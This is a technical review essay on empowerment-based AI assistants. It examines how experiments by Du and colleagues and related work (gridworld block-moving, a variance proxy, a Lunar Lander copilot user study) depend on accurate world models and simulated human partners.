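# How far experiments on empowerment-based assistance depend on accurate models and simulated humans

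## What empowerment measures and what an assistant must know to compute it

An empowerment-based AI assistant is rewarded for increasing what another agent, usually a person, is able to do. The more common approach is to infer the person's goal from their behaviour and work towards it. That inference goes wrong when the true goal is missing from the list of candidates, or when the person acts less rationally than the assistant's model of them assumes. An empowerment-based assistant needs no list of goals, but it does need to work out which options the person has, and that requires a model of the world and of whoever acts in it. Many of the experiments used small simulated worlds with exactly known rules, often with a program in place of the person, so it matters how much of their success depends on those two simplifications.

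### The setting

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), set the problem up in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. Time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some *state*, the assistant picks an *action*, and the *dynamics*, meaning the rules of the environment, determine the next state or the odds of each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions. The person has a policy too, and a goal that the assistant cannot see. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant's policy by trial and error so that it collects as much reward as possible over time, and Du and colleagues give it this reward:

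$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the human. The original term covers requirements unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions when the assistant is a robot. The last term is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, weighted by $c_{\text{emp}}$.

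In one example, a robot operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. Opening B and C raises the person's empowerment, and also opening A and D does not raise it further. To work this out, the robot must know the person's size and where each door leads, but not where the person wants to go.

### Influence measured in bits

The definition comes from information theory. *Entropy*, written $H$, measures uncertainty: a fair coin has 1 bit of it, and a uniform draw from $k$ possibilities has $\log_2 k$ bits. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an agent's actions $A$ and the state $S$ that follows, it is

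$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

or, put the other way round, how much an observer who sees only the final state could learn about the actions that led there. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treated the environment as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the message sent and its later sensor reading as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could achieve. If the agent observes the whole state, its empowerment in state $s$ over a *horizon* of $n$ future steps is

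$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid s)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n ; S_n \mid s)$$

With deterministic dynamics, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. The actions determine the final state, so $H(S_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_n)$ is zero and only $H(S_n)$ remains. If the agent can reach $k$ states, this entropy is at most $\log_2 k$, and the agent can achieve that maximum by choosing action sequences so that every reachable state is equally likely. On an endless open grid, with four moves and the option of staying put, Klyubin and colleagues get $2n^2+2n+1$ reachable cells after $n$ steps. Five steps give 61 cells, or 5.93 bits, because many of the 3,125 possible action sequences end in the same cell.

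Counting reachable outcomes overstates empowerment when there is noise. Suppose an agent has two commands and two possible destinations, but each command leads to the wrong destination one time in ten. Counting the two destinations gives 1 bit, but the capacity is only about 0.53 bits. If the commands don't affect the odds of reaching either destination, the capacity is zero.

The maximum in the formula describes what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent at the edge of a cliff. Being able to jump adds to its empowerment, but an agent that maximises empowerment will not jump, because its options at the bottom would be poor. They add that avoiding the jump depends on having a correct model of what happens to something that steps off a cliff.

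### A person in a corner

A one-step example with the same five actions shows how an assistant uses the measure. On open floor, a person can end up in any of five cells, which gives $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. Now suppose the person is in the corner of a room, with walls to the north and west. The cells to the east and south hold blocks too heavy for the person to move. All five actions leave the person in place, so there is one outcome and the score is 0 bits. If the assistant removes the eastern block, the person can stay or step east, which gives two outcomes and 1 bit. The least empowered cells in a maze that Klyubin and colleagues analysed also have a one-step value of 1 bit. Removing the southern block as well gives three outcomes and 1.58 bits, a smaller gain than from removing the first block.

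Now suppose the assistant can clear the eastern block only by pushing it one cell further east. The assistant's map shows floor in that cell, but there is actually a wall. The assistant predicts that a push will take the person from 0 bits to 1. When it pushes, the block doesn't move and the person still has 0 bits. The assistant calculated the capacity correctly for the world on its map. If the cell behind the southern block really is floor, the assistant predicts 1 bit for either push, and whether the person gets out depends on how it breaks the tie.

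### From an agent's own options to someone else's

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single quantity that could guide any organism or robot before it had a particular task. They pointed to board games such as Othello, where a player benefits from keeping many moves available. They did not have assistants in mind, and in their formula the actions and the sensor belong to the same agent, which tries to increase its own empowerment.

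Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, applied the measure to another agent, the player whom a computer-controlled companion follows through a dungeon game. The companion picks the action with the highest weighted sum of three expected quantities: the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), the companion's own empowerment (0.2), and a "transfer" term (0.3) for the influence of the companion's actions on what the player perceives. The transfer term keeps the companion close enough to help. Without it, the companion would not follow the player into a narrow corridor, because its own options shrink there. The researchers found the weights by experimenting, drew their evidence from scenes they designed themselves, and left the experience of human players to later work.

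Salge and Polani then proposed a similar combination as a general guide for robots that work around people, with the transfer term measured from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. In one of their simulations, a laser blocks a person's way but does not harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises it would stand there. These simulations were again small proofs of principle. Du and colleagues, who include Polani, say that to their knowledge they were the first to use the idea successfully with real users. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) later applied the idea to a language-model assistant, which learns to write the predictable parts of a text or program and leaves the real decisions to the human.

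### What the score needs

Salge and Polani acknowledge that a robot needs an adequate forward model to compute a person's empowerment. It must also identify the human in the scene and know what that human can do and perceive. The corner example likewise requires knowing the dynamics and the actions of everyone involved, and deciding which parts of the state count as outcomes.

An error in the assistant's model of the dynamics can reverse its choice of action. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on their open grid and computed five-step empowerment around it. If the box cannot move, it blocks paths, and an agent next to it has slightly less empowerment than elsewhere (as low as 5.86 bits, against 5.93). If the agent can push the box and perceives where it ends up, empowerment near the box rises as high as 7.79 bits. An assistant arranging boxes for someone else would therefore keep a fixed box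 out of the person's way and bring a movable one closer. If its model mistook one kind of box for the other, it would do the opposite.

Researchers can write down the environment's dynamics, let the assistant learn them, or give it *simulator access*, the ability to run the true environment forward from any state. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, argue that estimating another agent's empowerment requires simulator access and knowledge of that agent's action space, and cannot be done from observation alone. This claim may be too strong, since Salge and Polani cite a neural-network method that works without an explicit forward model. But an agent measuring its own empowerment can try any action, while an assistant watching a person sees only what that person does. The assistant would need data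 on options that a trapped person has never been able to use, and it cannot get that data by watching.

Salge and Polani point out that when a learned model has had too little training, its uncertainty lowers the empowerment score just as real noise in the world does. An assistant with a half-trained model will therefore undervalue places it does not yet understand, which is at least a cautious mistake. When a model is confidently wrong, like the map with the missing wall, no such uncertainty lowers the score.

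Because the formula takes a maximum, the assistant needs a list of the person's possible actions but no forecast of which ones they will choose. In the gridworld of Du and colleagues, the assistant assumes only that the human can step into any adjacent free cell. The list can still be wrong. For example, if the person in the corner could climb over the blocks, the true score there would not have been 0.

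The behaviour of everybody else does have to be forecast, because it forms part of the channel. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, write this out for one human and one robot:

$$p_{\pi_r}(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$$

The probability of each next state $s'$, given the human's action $a_h$, is an average over the actions $a_r$ that the robot's policy $\pi_r$ might select. A robot that moves blocks at random therefore lowers the person's empowerment just by being unpredictable. While the robot is still learning, its policy keeps changing, which also changes the quantity it is supposed to maximise.

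Salge and Polani isolated this effect in a simulation with the roles reversed. They mapped a robot's own empowerment near a human whose approach triggers a safety shutdown, and found that changing only the assumed distribution of the human's next three steps changed the map. In the dungeon game, a poor assumption of this kind altered the companion's behaviour. The companion treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so it tended to flee from the player it was meant to support. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this with a "trust" rule that removes from the forecast any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. They devised the rule themselves rather than deriving it from data on how players behave, and suggested learning the real distribution later.

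Some later measures, such as the *effective empowerment* of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) and the "choice" of Franzmeyer and colleagues, drop the maximum and use the helped agent's actual behaviour. To compute these, an assistant must also predict that agent's actions.

An agent's empowerment depends on what counts as an outcome. In a companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It does for someone who feels their hands move, but not for someone who only looks at the page. They count whatever the agent's sensors register. When the agent can push the box but cannot perceive it, the high values around the box disappear and empowerment returns to 5.93 bits across the whole grid. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of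 outcome explicit with a "sensor" matrix, which selects the components of the future state that an agent seeks to control.

An assistant's designer has to make this choice on the person's behalf, and a bad choice can let the assistant raise measured empowerment without helping. If the person in the corner gets eight buttons, each of which lights a lamp of a different colour, and the lamp counts as part of the state, the person has 9 possible outcomes and 3.17 bits of empowerment. That is more than on open floor, but the person is as stuck as before. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer an interface with wide influence over irrelevant details to one through which the human could attain every goal they might have. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) raises the related objection that channel capacity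 ignores goal attainment and people's limited rationality.

Choosing an outcome also means choosing when to measure it, because the horizon sets how far ahead the assistant looks. The dungeon companion at first defended the player only if it looked more steps ahead than the player had health points left, because otherwise the player's death fell outside the horizon. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by adding noise to the transition probabilities, so that a wounded character's actions fail more often and its empowerment drops sooner.

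### Scoring model, training partner and test partner

These ingredients all go into what this report calls the *scoring model*, the dynamics and assumed behaviour of others that software uses to compute the assistant's empowerment reward. Any experiment also involves two other stand-ins for reality, a training partner and a test partner. The *training partner* is the human or *simulated human* (a program playing the part) with whom the assistant learns. The *test partner* is the one with whom researchers evaluate it.

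The scoring model, the training partner and the test partner can each be wrong while the others are right. Suppose the assistant in the corner example has a perfect map, so the scoring model contains no error, but trains with a program that stands still until a path opens and then walks straight to its goal. The assistant may learn a way of shifting blocks that works well around someone who stands still but badly around a person who wanders into the gap while a block is moving. If the same program is also the test partner, the success rate will be high and the problem will go unnoticed. An experiment can also combine real people with a crude score. Du and colleagues did this in their user study, where they replaced empowerment with the variance of the end states of random simulated runs.

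Du and colleagues fold the person's movements into the transition function instead of giving the assistant the person's policy. The person is therefore part of the assistant's environment, and changing the training partner changes that environment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* describes earlier goal-agnostic work as mostly pairing one assistant with one simulated user. That is a fair generalisation, but it leaves out the people in Du and colleagues' user study. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that their theoretical results, when computed with a model of the human, apply to the real human only as far as the model is accurate.

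## Moving blocks for a simulated human in a gridworld

Du and colleagues first tested their reward in a program that resembles the corner example above. Blocks in a small grid separate a simulated human from its goal, and the human cannot move them. The assistant can move a block into any adjacent open space. It sees the positions of the human and the blocks, but not the goal. The human moves greedily, stepping towards the goal whenever it can, and a trial fails if the human has not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

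In the published table, the simulated human starts either in a randomly chosen corner closed off by two blocks or at the centre with a block on each of its four sides. Du and colleagues chose these layouts because empowerment is highest at the centre and lowest in a corner, and because a trapped person needs help most. They ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals.

### The assistants and their results

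The empowerment assistant scores a state by sampling 1,000 trajectories from it and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. Another version uses the *variance proxy*, which measures how widely the end states are spread and takes less computation.

The rival method, goal inference, keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after every action the human takes. Du and colleagues tested it with every cell as a candidate and with only two candidates, which didn't always include the true goal. An *oracle*, which is given the true goal, shows how fast an assistant could be with full information.

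| Assistant | Human in corner | Human in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
| Goal inference, small set with the true goal | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, small set without the true goal | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Goal inference, large set | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
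| Variance proxy | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

The percentages are the share of trials in which the human reached the goal, and the step counts are averages over those successful trials only. This is probably why goal inference in the centre looks faster with the large set (2.27 steps) than with a short, correct list (2.57 steps). Half of the trials with the large set failed, so the average leaves them out.

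Goal inference works better than empowerment when the list of goals is short and correct. It never failed and was faster in both layouts. The empowerment assistant took about 1.3 times as long as the oracle in the corner layout and 2.5 times as long in the centre layout. The gap may be wider in the centre because there are four ways out instead of two, so an assistant that does not know the goal is more likely to open the wrong side first.

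A perfect success rate is easier to achieve here than it sounds, because the grid is small and the time limit is long. The human moves at most one cell per step, so the oracle's 1.91 steps mean that the average goal was no more than two cells from the centre. The time limit is about 200 times what the empowerment assistant needed on average. An assistant could be very slow and still score 100%, so the success rate mostly measures whether the human gets permanently stuck.

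### How goal inference gets stuck

Goal inference fails when the assistant is mistaken or unsure about the goal and moves a block onto it. The simulated human walks up to the block, cannot go further, and waits in the adjacent cell. Because the human no longer moves, the assistant gets no new evidence about the goal. It therefore does not revise its estimate, and the block stays there until time runs out.

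The stall depends on both the human's inaction and how the assistant interprets it. One reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues asked exactly how the baseline updates its probabilities, and the published description still does not give the rule. Under a different rule, waiting could be strong evidence that the goal is covered. Suppose the assistant gives the covered cell a 10% chance of being the goal and an open cell a 90% chance. Suppose also that a human would wait beside the block on 90% of steps if heading for the covered cell, but on only 10% if heading for the open one. After one step of waiting, Bayes' rule makes the two goals equally likely. After a second, the covered cell has a 90% chance of being the goal, and the assistant should uncover it.

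This remedy works only if the covered cell is on the list. If the true goal is missing, its probability starts at zero and waiting cannot raise it, so the assistant needs another kind of signal. A real person would probably point at the block, complain, or try to get round it. Going round the block would not reach a goal underneath it, but would keep producing evidence that something was wrong. The simulated human does none of this, and Du and colleagues did not test a version that does.

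All of the empowerment assistant's advantage comes from these stalled trials, because goal inference was faster on average in the trials where it succeeded. With the true goal missing from the small set, 55 of the 100 trials in the centre succeeded, in 3.3 steps on average. If a more communicative human had got the other 45 moving again, those trials could have averaged about 6.6 steps before goal inference became slower overall than empowerment, which averaged 4.8. The equivalent limit in the corner, where only eight trials stalled, is 13.6 steps. Six or seven steps leave little time to notice a mistake and undo it, so empowerment might still have been faster in the centre, but its large lead in success rate, 100% against 55%, would have disappeared.

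Du and colleagues suggest that a goal-inference assistant could switch to maximising empowerment when it gets stuck. The assistant would then move the block away from the waiting human. They leave this hybrid to future work.

### The simulated human's part in the empowerment result

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues explain on their project page that the empowerment assistant avoids the stall because blocking the human would reduce their empowerment. This is true of a block in the human's way, but the assistant does not know where the goal is and so has no particular reason to keep blocks off it.

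The assistant uncovers the goal because the human comes and stands next to the block. Suppose the score looks one step ahead and counts only where the human can end up. On open floor with one block beside it, the human has four possible outcomes, including staying put, or 2 bits. Moving the block away raises this to five outcomes, or 2.32 bits, so the assistant moves it and uncovers the goal. If the human had given up and waited on the other side of the room, the block would not have lowered the one-step score, and the assistant could have left it there.

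A long horizon weakens the incentive even when the human waits beside the block. On a five-by-five grid with four blocks that don't close off any area, the human can eventually reach 21 cells, whether or not one of the blocks covers the goal. The assistant's ability to recover from its own mistake therefore depends on how far ahead it looks.

The simulated human tends to walk up to an obstacle and wait there, which hurts goal inference and helps empowerment. Some people would do the same, so this does not make the result wrong, but the comparison would probably come out differently with a person who complains, and differently again with one who wanders off.

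The task also suits empowerment because, as another reviewer of Du and colleagues pointed out, increasing the number of reachable states in this environment directly increases the chance of reaching the goal. A trapped human with a random goal needs a way out, and the score rewards the assistant for making one. A goal at the end of a narrow tunnel would be a harder test, because going there reduces the human's options.

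The same reviewer found it unclear how the gridworld experiment uses reinforcement learning. The assistant may pick the block move with the best score without any learning, in which case it has no training partner. If it did learn, the only partner Du and colleagues describe for this experiment is the same greedy human it is tested with.

### Exact rules, and an ambiguity about what counts

The scoring model used the grid's exact dynamics. In the formal problem, the assistant does not know the transition function, but Du and colleagues' procedure for computing the proxy samples trajectories from that same function. They describe no learned model of the grid and no trial in which the assistant had a wrong one, so the missing-wall mistake from the corner example could not happen here. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which reruns the gridworld with more blocks,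 says the goal-inference baseline also had access to a world model, so the lack of one does not explain why that baseline lost.

It is less clear whose moves the trajectories contain. Du and colleagues say that the score counts the distinct states in which "the blocks and the human end up", so the blocks' positions count as outcomes. But because the human cannot move the blocks, those positions can differ between end states only if the assistant also moves during the sampled trajectories.

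If the blocks don't move, including their positions doesn't change the score, which is the logarithm of the number of cells the human can reach. A human trapped in a corner correctly gets 0 bits. If the assistant moves blocks at random during the trajectories, the same human can get a much higher score. For example, the human might be in the north-west corner of a large grid, with one block to the east and one to the south. Before the human can move, the assistant can push the eastern block further east or down to the diagonal cell, push the southern block further south or across to the diagonal cell, or do nothing. The human controls none of this, but the five possible end states give it 2.32 bits, the same one-step score as a free human on open floor.

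A score of the latter kind would measure how much the human and the assistant can rearrange the room between them. It might still favour layouts with plenty of open space, and so help the human in this task, but it would not measure the human's empowerment. The channel formula in the previous section averages over the assistant's moves, which makes them a source of noise, whereas counting end states treats them as extra options. The paper's description fits either version. Du and colleagues have released their code, and checking the rollout function in the gridworld directory would show which one they used.

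Sampling also introduces its own error. In the endless open grid, five steps lead to 61 cells through 3,125 possible action sequences. Only one of those sequences ends five cells due east, so a sample of 1,000 random trajectories misses that cell about 73% of the time. On average, the sample reaches around 55 of the 61 cells, which gives an estimate of 5.79 bits instead of 5.93. This error is small and matters mainly when two block moves have nearly equal scores.

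### The variance proxy

Counting distinct states stops working when positions are continuous, because almost every random trajectory ends somewhere slightly different. The methods for estimating empowerment in such environments were also too slow for an assistant that has to learn while a person plays. Du and colleagues therefore designed the variance proxy, which works as follows:

1. Start from the state whose score the assistant needs.
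2. Take random actions for a fixed number of steps, and record the final state.
3. Repeat this a set number of times from the same starting state.
4. Flatten the recorded final states into a list of numbers and compute its variance.

The variance then replaces empowerment in the reward. The idea is that an agent acting at random ends up in widely scattered places if it has many options, and in nearly the same place every time if it is trapped.

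Even without noise, however, more scatter does not always mean more options. Suppose one lift stops only at floors 0 and 10, and another stops at all eleven floors from 0 to 10. If a passenger is equally likely to get out at any stop, the variance is 25 for the first lift and 10 for the second. But the first lift gives its passenger 1 bit of choice and the second gives 3.46 bits, so the proxy wrongly ranks the first lift higher.

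The result can also depend on how the program encodes a state. If the flattening step pools every coordinate into one list, as the notation suggests, then a human permanently stuck in column 1, row 5 produces the list 1, 5, 1, 5, ..., which has a variance of 4, while a human equally stuck in column 3, row 3 gets a variance of 0. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues asked for detail on how the formulation of the state space affects the proxy. Du and colleagues left a rigorous study of the proxy's properties to future work.

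They offer two pieces of evidence for it. One is a picture of a swinging pendulum's states, scored by the proxy and by known empowerment values. Both maps peak where the pendulum stands upright and are comparatively low where it has too little energy to swing over the top. The other is the gridworld comparison, which they added after reviewers asked how much accuracy the proxy loses.

In the corner, replacing the sampled count with the proxy lowered success from 100% to 99% and raised the mean from 5.24 steps to 8.79 (68%). In the centre, success stayed at 100% while the mean rose from 4.8 steps to 6.71 (40%). The drop in success is a single trial, too small a difference to show that the proxy succeeds less often. Du and colleagues attribute it to the proxy's inaccuracy, which can occasionally lead the assistant to block the goal, much as goal inference does. The slowdown is substantial,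 but with a time limit of 1,000 steps it had almost no chance of causing failures.

This is the only experiment in the paper that compares a better estimator of empowerment with a worse one. The assistant used the exact rules of the gridworld in both cases, so the extra steps resulted from the cruder estimate. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of an inaccurate model of the gridworld.

### Why the proxy needs equal noise

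The proxy has a more serious weakness when some states are noisier than others. Suppose a person's actions shift an outcome by an amount with variance 1, and the environment adds random noise. If both are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), the capacity of the channel is

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}\right)$$

while the proxy simply adds the two variances, $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$.

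In a state with noise variance 1, the proxy is 2 and the capacity is 0.5 bits. In a state with noise variance 9, the proxy is 10 and the capacity is 0.08 bits. An assistant using the proxy would steer the person towards the noisier state, where the person has less than a sixth as much control.

If the noise is the same everywhere, the proxy and the capacity rank states in the same order. For example, with noise of variance 1, raising the signal's variance from 1 to 4 raises the proxy from 2 to 5 and the capacity from 0.5 bits to 1.16. Du and colleagues state that the proxy relies on homogeneous noise and on a high ratio of signal to noise. When the signal's variance is much larger than the noise's, small differences in noise barely change the proxy.

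A reviewer of Du and colleagues gave the example of an assistant steering a wheelchair, which can cross the road at a pedestrian crossing or in the middle of traffic. Using the crossing almost always gets the passenger to the other side, while crossing in traffic can end in many ways, most of them out of the passenger's control. The proxy would score the dangerous route higher because its outcomes vary more. The chairs who summarised the reviews also listed the noise assumption and the simplistic domains among the paper's clear limitations.

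If the blocks stand still during the sampled trajectories, the gridworld does not test this weakness, because its rules as described contain no randomness. Something else would then have to cause the extra steps, such as the difference between counting end states and measuring their spread. If the trajectories included the assistant's random moves, those moves would act as noise from the human's point of view, with more noise wherever blocks had more room to move.

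## Lunar Lander: from simulated pilots to twenty people

Du and colleagues designed the variance proxy for their second experiment, in which a person and a copilot steer the same spacecraft in the computer game Lunar Lander. The player must use a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags, whose position changes with each attempt. An attempt fails if the craft crashes, leaves the screen or runs out of time. Most people find the game very difficult because it demands fast reactions.

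### One lander, two pilots

The control scheme comes from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018). At each step the person chooses one of six commands, which combine the main engine (on or off) with the side thrusters (left, right or neither). The copilot receives this command along with the craft's position, speed, tilt and rotation, and whether its legs touch the ground, but it does not receive the location of the flags. It then selects which of the six commands the craft carries out.

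To decide, the copilot uses *Q-values*, which are estimates of the total future reward that would follow each command. A neural network learns them from experience. The copilot rules out commands with low Q-values and picks, from the rest, the one most similar to the person's. In the version by Reddy and colleagues, a command $a$ stays available in state $s$ if

$$Q(s,a) - Q_{\min}(s) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\bigl(Q_{\max}(s) - Q_{\min}(s)\bigr)$$

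where $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the values of the worst and best commands. With $\alpha = 1$, all six stay available and the person's command always goes through. With $\alpha = 0$, only the best one is left, and the person's command serves merely as information. Reddy and colleagues used 0.6 with people, so a command passed if its value lay at least 40% of the way from the worst to the best.

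Du and colleagues' copilot earns a reward for landing at the flags, but it can infer the flags' location only from the person's commands. It stores the last 20 commands, which cover 0.4 seconds if the game runs at 50 steps per second, as it did in Reddy and colleagues' work.

The landing reward encourages the copilot to work out where the person is heading, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of learning tries to infer the goal implicitly. A reviewer of their paper argued, fairly, that the copilot combines goal-oriented and goal-agnostic help, so the experiment cannot show how people would fare with an assistant trained on empowerment alone. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) say that empowerment-based assistance typically performs worse than goal inference because the assistant does not directly help the human achieve a goal. This fits the gridworld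 results when the list of goals is short and correct, but the lander copilot was directly rewarded for reaching the goal.

### What the bonus rewards

The empowerment copilot receives the landing reward plus a bonus, which is the variance proxy multiplied by a small weight. From each state, the program runs 10 random trajectories (rollouts) in the game and computes the proxy from the lander's final positions. The baseline copilot learns the same way but without the bonus.

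Reddy and colleagues' method can be used when nobody has a model of the dynamics, because it learns only from what happens during play. But adding the empowerment bonus requires access to a simulator, at least while the copilot is learning. Once trained, the copilot could fly without the simulated rollouts.

Ten rollouts give a rough estimate. If the final positions followed a bell curve, the variance computed from ten of them would typically be off by almost half its true value. These errors partly average out over thousands of training steps.

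In these rollouts, random commands drive the lander directly, so the score doesn't depend on the person's habits or the copilot's overrides. Du and colleagues describe the empowerment of the shared system as coupled, because both parties control the same lander. But a copilot that ignored every command would leave the person with no empowerment and still receive the same bonus in any given state as an obedient one. The person keeps some influence only because the copilot allows commands that are nearly as good as its own and needs the person's commands to find the flags.

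The bonus does reward room to manoeuvre. Random thrust can carry the lander to widely scattered places when it is high up and steady, but when it is low and falling fast, every rollout ends at about the same height because the lander hits the ground. This gives the copilot an incentive to slow the lander before it gets too low.

Du and colleagues count it as an advantage that this stabilising behaviour emerged without a hand-written rule. Reddy and colleagues did write one, a penalty for speed and tilt. Du and colleagues mention only landing when they describe the reward their two copilots share, and they do not compare the empowerment bonus with a simple penalty. The bonus may therefore have worked only by teaching the copilot to fly slowly and upright, which a simpler rule could also have done.

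### Landing with simulated pilots

Before recruiting people, Du and colleagues tested the copilots with simulated pilots of the kind Reddy and colleagues had devised. They first trained a pilot that could see the flags, and it landed successfully in 58.2% of attempts. They then impaired it in several ways.

| Simulated pilot | Behaviour | No copilot | Baseline copilot | Empowerment copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
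| Noop | Gives no commands | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Laggy | Repeats its last command with probability 0.85 | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy | Gives a wrong command with probability 0.3 | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Sensor | Steers left or right towards the flags, never uses the main engine | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

Du and colleagues trained two copilots with each pilot, one with the bonus and one without, for 500 attempts. They then tested every copilot with every pilot over 100 attempts and averaged the results over 10 repetitions with different random seeds. The table gives the best result for each pilot, which may come from a copilot trained with a different pilot. They tried bonus weights from 0.00001 to 10 and kept 0.001, which performed best. The baseline has no bonus weight to tune, so this search may have given the empowerment copilot a slight advantage.

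Noisy's gain of 22 points is the largest, but it's partly the result of a weak baseline. Noisy did worse with the baseline copilot than with no copilot. In the experiments of Reddy and colleagues, a copilot without the bonus raised their Noisy pilot's success from 15% to 24%. If the baseline here had also reached 24%, the gain from the bonus would have been about 7 points. The two experiments differ in their details, and Reddy and colleagues chose a separate $\alpha$ for each pilot, so 24% is only a rough guide to what a better-tuned baseline might achieve.

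Noop never presses anything, so it gives the copilot no information about the flags and cannot use extra options. The bonus still raised its success rate from 5.9% to 9.7%. This improvement must come from the copilot flying better on its own, which may also explain some of the gain for Noisy and Sensor.

Laggy was the only pilot that did not benefit from the bonus. Its difference of 1.1 points is within the range expected by chance with about 1,000 attempts per copilot.

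### Twenty people and two copilots

Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people aged 21 to 49. Each had 25 practice attempts and then played 50 attempts with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The order varied between participants so that improvement at the game would not favour either copilot. Both copilots had already trained for 500 attempts with the Laggy pilot, and they kept learning from each participant during the 50 measured attempts.

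Participants landed successfully in an average of 17% of attempts with the baseline copilot (standard deviation between people of 9 points) and 33% with the empowerment copilot (standard deviation of 7 points). The difference, about eight more landings in 50 attempts, is statistically significant ($p < 0.0001$).

Du and colleagues report no success rate for participants flying alone, so the study shows that one copilot was better than the other, but not how much either improved on having no copilot. The missing comparison matters because the baseline copilot made the Noisy pilot worse, and it may have done the same to some people.

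Participants also rated seven statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). With seven comparisons, one can easily look significant by chance, so Du and colleagues also give p-values after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons.

| Statement | Empowerment | Baseline | p before correction | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
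| I had enough control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful commands | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| The copilot helped too little | 3 | 3.45 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| The copilot helped too much | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| The copilot got better over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
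| The copilot improved my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

Three differences are significant before the correction, but only one remains significant after it: participants found that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. The statement about control is closest to the idea of empowerment, but the evidence for a difference on that statement is only suggestive. Even with the empowerment copilot, the average participant agreed slightly that the copilot often overrode useful commands.

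When asked to compare the two copilots directly, participants leaned towards the empowerment copilot, with an average answer of 4.9, where 4 is neutral. The most common answer was 7, but answers varied widely. According to participants' comments, the empowerment copilot kept the lander steadier but gave them less control over the left and right thrusters, and most were able to use this trade-off to their advantage. The baseline copilot sometimes took over and flew away from the flags.

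### Why people gained when Laggy did not

The results of the user study and the simulations seem to conflict. The bonus made no difference for the simulated pilot Laggy, but people gained 16 points from it when they flew with copilots trained with Laggy.

Part of the answer is that Laggy played different roles in the simulations and the user study. In the simulations, Laggy was the test partner, and the figures of 38.4% and 37.3% are its results with whichever copilot suited it best. In the user study, it was the training partner. A copilot with the bonus could be no better for Laggy and still be much better for everyone else. Results for every pairing of training and test partner would settle this, but Du and colleagues publish only the best result for each pilot.

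The bonus may also have helped the copilot work with a new pilot. The baseline's success rate was 38.4% with Laggy and 17% with people, a drop of 21 points. The empowerment copilot's rate dropped by only 4 points, from 37.3% to 33%. A copilot without the bonus has to learn what Laggy's commands reveal about the flags, and what it learns may mislead it when a person presses the keys differently, whereas slowing the lander down helps almost any pilot. The comparison is rough, because the figures for Laggy come from the best of several copilots and those for people include attempts made while the copilot was still learning. The smaller drop does fit what participants said about the steadier flight.

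People may make different mistakes from Laggy. Laggy picks the right command but is slow to switch to it, holding each choice for about 7 steps, or 0.13 seconds, on average. Beginners also press wrong keys and misjudge their speed, which makes them more like Noisy, which gained more from the bonus than they did. Du and colleagues did not compare participants' commands with those of the simulated pilots, so this explanation is a guess. Unlike the simulated pilots, people can also adapt, for example by leaving the main engine to a copilot that handles it well and concentrating on direction.

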